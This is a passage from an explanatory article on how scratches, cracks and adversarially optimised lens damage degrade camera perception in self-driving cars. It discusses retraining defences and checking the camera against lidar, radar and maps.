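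Training with adversarial damage also helped with real damaged signs. Training with common image faults alone raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.4%, and adding adversarial damage raised it by another 2 percentage points. Most of the benefit for accidental damage may therefore come from showing the model more varied pictures.

He and colleagues retrained md4all with random simulated scratches on about half of the training images. When they optimised new scratches against the retrained model, the attack was about as strong as before. With no scratch present, the retrained model estimated distances more accurately than the original by day but less accurately at night.

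Prabhakar and colleagues present their crack simulator as a way to make driving systems more resilient. Their reported detection scores come from pretrained detectors, so they measure how much cracks harm detection, not whether training on simulated cracks helps. Such training could help with accidental damage if the simulated cracks have realistic blur and distortion. Otherwise, the detector may learn to ignore sharp white lines that a road camera would never record.

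An attacker who can choose among many cracks is harder to stop. In the invented example of 200 simulated cracks, training would have to cut each crack's success rate fortyfold, from 2% to about 0.05%, to lower the attacker's chance of finding one that works to 10% (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 10%). It would be useful to retrain a detector on random cracks, then test it on real cracks and on simulated ones chosen to fool the retrained detector.

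### Comparing the camera with other sensors

Lidar, radar or a second camera can provide a check that doesn't depend on the damaged lens. If a scratch makes a car 20 metres away appear to be at 26 metres, a lidar measurement of 20 metres reveals the discrepancy. A single disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but if the two disagree repeatedly in the same part of the view, and only when headlights are on, a scratch is a likely cause.

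The benefit depends on how the car combines its sensors. Suppose, for illustration, that the camera misses 20% of obstacles and the radar misses 10%, independently of each other, and that each reports a false obstacle 1% of the time.

| The car brakes if | Missed obstacles | False obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| either sensor reports an obstacle | 2% | 2% |
| both sensors report an obstacle | 28% | 0.01% |

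If a crack then hides the obstacle from the camera completely, the first rule still misses only 10% of obstacles, while the second misses all of them because it waits for the camera to confirm the radar signal. He and colleagues similarly note that the effect of distance errors depends on how much weight the system gives to the camera.

Redundancy can also fail when one cause disables several sensors. Two cameras behind the same cracked windscreen may both have a poor view, and the light-bending film from Munich misled both cameras and lidar. A second camera does not help if the software needs both views for one measurement, as with the false surface in the scratched stereo camera.

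Lidar can measure the shape of a damaged sign but helps little in reading a rusty number on it. A map with stored speed limits and stop signs would be a better check, as long as it is up to date. When the map differs from the camera's reading, the car can obey the lower speed limit or prepare to stop, and report the sign for inspection.
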